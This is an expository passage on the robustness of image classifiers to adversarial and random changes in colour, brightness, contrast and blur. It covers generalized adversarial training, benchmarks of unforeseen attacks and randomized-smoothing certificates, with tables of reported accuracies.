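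In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) use gradients to search for worst-case settings, restarting from several points. When they combined five transformations, ten steps from each of five starting points found more errors than a grid search and took far less computation.

### Adversarial changes of colour

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers by changing hue (the position on the colour wheel) and saturation (colourfulness). They tried up to 1,000 random combinations per picture, stopping when the classifier made a mistake. Each combination shifts all pixels by the same amount and leaves the largest of each pixel's three colour values unchanged. A frog may turn purple, but a person can still recognise it.

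The attack cut the accuracy of a standard network, VGG16, from 93.6% to 5.7%. It cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model from 87.3% to 8.4%, so adversarial training gave almost no protection. Training VGG16 on randomly recoloured pictures worked far better, with 69.1% accuracy under the attack and 89.9% on clean pictures.

This test is severe because it allows any hue and, in the later tries, almost any saturation. It shows that L∞ robustness doesn't extend to large colour changes, but it doesn't show how well robust models handle moderate changes in lighting.

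### Adversarial brightness and contrast

Hsiung and colleagues tested narrower ranges. Their brightness attack adds between −0.2 and 0.2 to every pixel. Their contrast attack multiplies every pixel by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, an operation called brightness in Pillow. The saturation factor has the same range, and hue can again take any value.

They also trained networks on these attacks and called the method generalized adversarial training (GAT). The table gives worst-case accuracy in percent for ResNet-50 networks. The combined attack uses all four colour and lighting changes plus a rotation of up to 10 degrees. The pixel attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of four L∞ attacks, with a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

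| | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | CIFAR-10, GAT | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, L∞-trained | ImageNet, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2 | 87.0 | 82.1 | 76.1 | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| Brightness (addition) | 92.1 | 77.0 | 80.4 | 69.2 | 53.6 | 57.7 |
| "Contrast" (multiplication) | 93.7 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 71.8 | 55.9 | 58.1 |
| Hue | 81.8 | 70.8 | 80.6 | 50.9 | 38.1 | 51.0 |
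| Saturation | 94.0 | 84.8 | 80.8 | 72.5 | 58.4 | 58.1 |
| Combined | 44.2 | 21.3 | 66.6 | 20.6 | 9.0 | 38.9 |
| Pixel attack | 0.0 | 49.2 | 41.9 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 20.9 |

The L∞-trained networks lose more accuracy than the standard ones under both lighting attacks. On CIFAR-10, the brightness attack lowers the L∞-trained network's accuracy by 10.0 points and the standard network's by 3.1.

The L∞-trained networks' lower clean accuracy doesn't explain their greater vulnerability, because the gap remains when Hsiung and colleagues count only initially correct predictions. The brightness attack overturns 11.7% of these for the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network and 3.3% for the standard one. On ImageNet, the shares are 14.6% and 9.5%. All seven L∞-trained networks they tested, on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), were more vulnerable to both lighting attacks than the standard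 network of the same architecture.

This effect is much larger than in the CIFAR-10-C results, where brightening lowered a robust model's accuracy by only 0.2 points on average. The attack can darken pictures, which the benchmark never does, and it takes the worst setting for each picture instead of an average. Darkening seems more likely than the worst-case choice to explain the gap, though the two tests also used different robust networks.

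Among the three L∞-trained Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10, the brightness attack reduced accuracy most (17.1 points) for the network most robust to pixel attacks and least (15.0 points) for the network least robust to them. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that greater robustness to pixel attacks improves robustness to brightness changes.

### Several changes at once

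Combining attacks widens the gap between standard and L∞-trained networks. On ImageNet, attacking hue and saturation together left the standard network with 45.8% accuracy, about 60% of its clean accuracy, and the L∞-trained one with 33.9%, about 54%. With all five changes, the standard network kept 27% of its clean accuracy and the L∞-trained one kept 14%. On CIFAR-10, one of the L∞-trained Wide-ResNets had 7.9% accuracy, compared with 29.9% for its standard counterpart.

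A lighting change can also remove much of the pixel robustness that adversarial training provides. The L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network had 53.5% accuracy under a 20-step L∞ attack, but 19.1% when the attacker could also choose the brightness and the multiplying factor. A darkened picture is already outside the training radius before the pixel attack starts.

The order in which an attack applies its changes also matters. On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues overturned 58.2% of the L∞-trained network's correct predictions when they multiplied the pixel values before adding the L∞ perturbation, and 48.8% when they reversed the order. Their full attack therefore searches over orders as well as settings.

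Hsiung and colleagues also ranked ten leading robust CIFAR-10 models by their resistance to pixel attacks and to two versions of a combined attack, which choose the order of the component attacks differently. The pixel-attack ranking had correlations of only 0.36 and 0.38 with the two combined-attack rankings. This is weak evidence that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated, because the combined-attack rankings had a correlation of just 0.16 with each other. The ten models may be too similar to rank reliably.

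### Training on the worst settings

GAT trains the network against the combined attack with the usual min-max objective. For each batch, it picks an order for the transformations, searches for harmful settings with seven gradient steps for each, and updates the network on the resulting images. Training from scratch was unstable, so Hsiung and colleagues started from networks already adversarially trained against L∞ perturbations.

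The GAT networks are by far the most robust to the combined attack. Compared with L∞ training alone, however, their pixel robustness is 7.3 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.0 points lower on ImageNet, and their clean accuracy is 4.9 and 2.4 points lower. On SVHN, clean accuracy instead rises from 90.3% to 93.6%, while accuracy under the pixel attack falls from 44.2% to 38.2%.

Against brightness changes alone, the standard CIFAR-10 network loses more accuracy than the GAT network but remains more accurate, at 92.1% compared with 80.4%. Someone who expects only moderate lighting changes and no attacks on pixels would do better with the standard network.

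It is unclear whether training needs the worst settings or only varied ones. Sehwag and colleagues compared training on the worst of ten random settings with training on a single random setting. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, both methods gave similar worst-case accuracy, but using a single setting took about a sixth of the computation. On full ImageNet, they trained one network on 24 transformations, picking one at random for each picture. Average worst-case accuracy rose from 21.4% to 50.0%, with no loss of accuracy on clean pictures.

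Hsiung and colleagues found the opposite. A network given L∞ adversarial training, then more adversarial training on randomly altered pictures, reached 47.5% accuracy under the combined attack, about 20 points below GAT. But they altered the training pictures once, in advance, whereas Sehwag and colleagues drew a new setting at every step. Drawing new settings covers much more of the range, which could explain the disagreement.

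All of these methods need a formula for the change, and real changes in lighting or weather seldom have one. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, replaces the formula with a learned model of natural variation, a network G that turns a picture x and a setting δ into an altered picture. The training problem becomes:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of { max over δ of L(θ, G(x, δ), y) }

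The maximum runs over the few numbers in δ instead of over every pixel. But the classifier learns to resist only the changes that G can produce, so if G models dim light poorly, training gives poor protection against it.

### Attacks that training did not include

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark of six attacks for networks trained on something else. One is an adversarial fog, in which the attacker controls the texture of the haze. The others are an L1 attack (which limits the summed pixel changes), warping, snow, striped noise, and changes to a picture's JPEG coefficients. For each attack, a network's score compares its accuracy with the best that adversarial training on that same attack achieves, over six strengths:

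score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies)

On ImageNet-100, a standard network had an average score of 14.0. L∞ training raised the score to 42.3 at a radius of 4/255, but it fell to 31.8 at 32/255. Increasing the radius beyond 4/255 kept improving resistance to L∞ attacks up to 16/255, but reduced resistance to other changes. The best L2-trained network scored 50.7.

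Adversarial training thus also helps against some attacks outside its radius. But only the fog attack resembles a photometric transformation, and the L1 and JPEG attacks are similar to those used in training. The average could therefore rise without any improvement on fog.

### A guarantee for every brightness in a range

A failed attack proves nothing unless the search covers every setting. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, prove robustness over a continuous range with randomized smoothing, which smooths a classifier's output and not the picture. They take an ordinary network h and build a new classifier g, which alters the picture many times at random settings ε and returns the most frequent answer:

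g(x) = the class that h returns most often for T(x, ε)

The proof relies on how the transformation combines with itself. Brightening by a and then by a random ε is the same as brightening once by a + ε:

(x + a) + ε = x + (a + ε)

The votes on a brightened picture therefore come from the same family of pictures as the votes on the original, only centred on a instead of 0. Suppose that ε is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, that the top class gets at least a share p₁ of the votes, and that the runner-up gets at most p₂. Then g returns the same class for every shift a with:

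|a| < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

With σ = 0.2, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.26. In the worst case, h is right for every random shift below 0.26, which covers 90% of the draws, and wrong for the 10% above it. Brightening the picture moves the centre of the draws upward, and the right class keeps its majority until the centre reaches 0.26.

The guarantee does not account for clipping, which breaks the rule that successive brightness shifts add up. If a pixel of 0.9 is brightened by 0.3, clipped to 1 and then darkened by 0.3, it ends at 0.7 instead of returning to 0.9. The guarantee therefore covers shifts computed without clipping, but not photographs whose highlights are already clipped.

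Smoothing with independent noise on every pixel gives the same formula, but the certificate then limits the L2 norm of the whole change. With the same σ and vote shares, the certified L2 radius is also 0.26. Adding the same amount to every value in a CIFAR-10 picture produces a change with an L2 norm about 55 times that amount, so the certificate covers uniform shifts of only 0.0046, or about one step on the 0-to-255 scale. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture, it covers less than a fifth of a step. For a typical CIFAR-10 picture, it would cover contrast factors down to about 0.98. It wouldn't cover even the mildest defocus blur in CIFAR-10-C, which changes pictures by an L2 norm of 0.43 on average.

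### Certificates for contrast and blur

Multiplying pixel values by one factor and then another is the same as multiplying once by their product, so the logarithms of the factors add, just as brightness shifts do. Contrast around the mean combines the same way because it leaves the mean unchanged. Li and colleagues certify robustness to multiplication, which they too call contrast, alone and together with brightness shifts.

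For Gaussian blur, the variances add. Blurring with σ = 3 pixels and then σ = 4 is the same as blurring once with σ = 5, since 9 + 16 = 25. A variance can't be negative, so Li and colleagues draw it from an exponential distribution, which suits the problem neatly. Adding a fixed amount v to an exponential draw gives the same distribution as keeping only the draws above v. The votes on a picture that already has blur v are therefore just the votes on the original picture at blurs above v. With an average variance of μ, the guarantee holds for:

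v < −μ · log(1 − p₁ + p₂)

With μ = 10 and the same vote shares as before, v can reach about 16, which is a blur of σ = 4 pixels. A fifth of the draws lie above 16. If all of h's mistakes fall there, they make up half of those draws, and the right class loses its majority.

The table shows the results in percent for 500 test pictures from each dataset. The attacks search for the worst setting in the same range, and the standard networks have no smoothing.

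| | Certified, smoothed | Under attack, smoothed | Under attack, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness ±0.4 | 87.0 | 87.4 | 42.6 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness and multiplication ±40% | 82.4 | 85.8 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur up to σ = 4 | 63.6 | 65.8 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet, brightness ±0.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| ImageNet, brightness and multiplication ±40% | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian blur up to σ = 6 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |

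For multiplication alone, the certified accuracy on ImageNet was 63.6%. The certified figures are close to the accuracy under attack, so the proved bounds are nearly tight. Certifying brightness lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet only slightly, from 74.4% for the standard network to 72.2% for the smoothed classifier. Certifying blur lowers it more, to 59.2%, probably because blurring a photograph removes information that an unclipped brightness shift preserves.

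Li and colleagues obtained these guarantees by training the networks behind g on pictures randomly altered by the same transformations, with an extra term that rewards consistent answers. The certification method only requires running a network on altered pictures, so anyone could apply it to a published L∞-trained model and count the pictures it certifies. Given how such models perform under adversarial brightness changes, the count would probably be lower than for a standard network with the same smoothing.

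Certification takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues used 100,000 random draws per picture for these transformations. Because the vote shares are estimated from those draws, each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

Defocus blur needs a different approach, because two defocus blurs don't combine into a third. Averaging over a disc twice gives more weight to the centre than to the edge, and no single disc does that. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a surrogate network that imitates the transformation in a form where settings do add:

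T(θ, x) ≈ H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x))

F₁ encodes the setting θ, F₂ encodes the picture, and H turns their sum into the altered picture. Random noise is added to both the setting and the sum. The certified range is then the usual range divided by a factor of at least 1, which grows as the encoded setting and the encoded picture differ more in how they respond to a change.

The proof applies to the surrogate, and it extends to the real blur only if the surrogate approximates that blur closely enough. Hao and colleagues bound the effect of the approximation error and consider it negligible in practice. If the exact procedure for a blur is known, a researcher can compare the surrogate with it on as many images as needed. A learned model of real lighting is harder to check because there is no exact procedure to compare it with.
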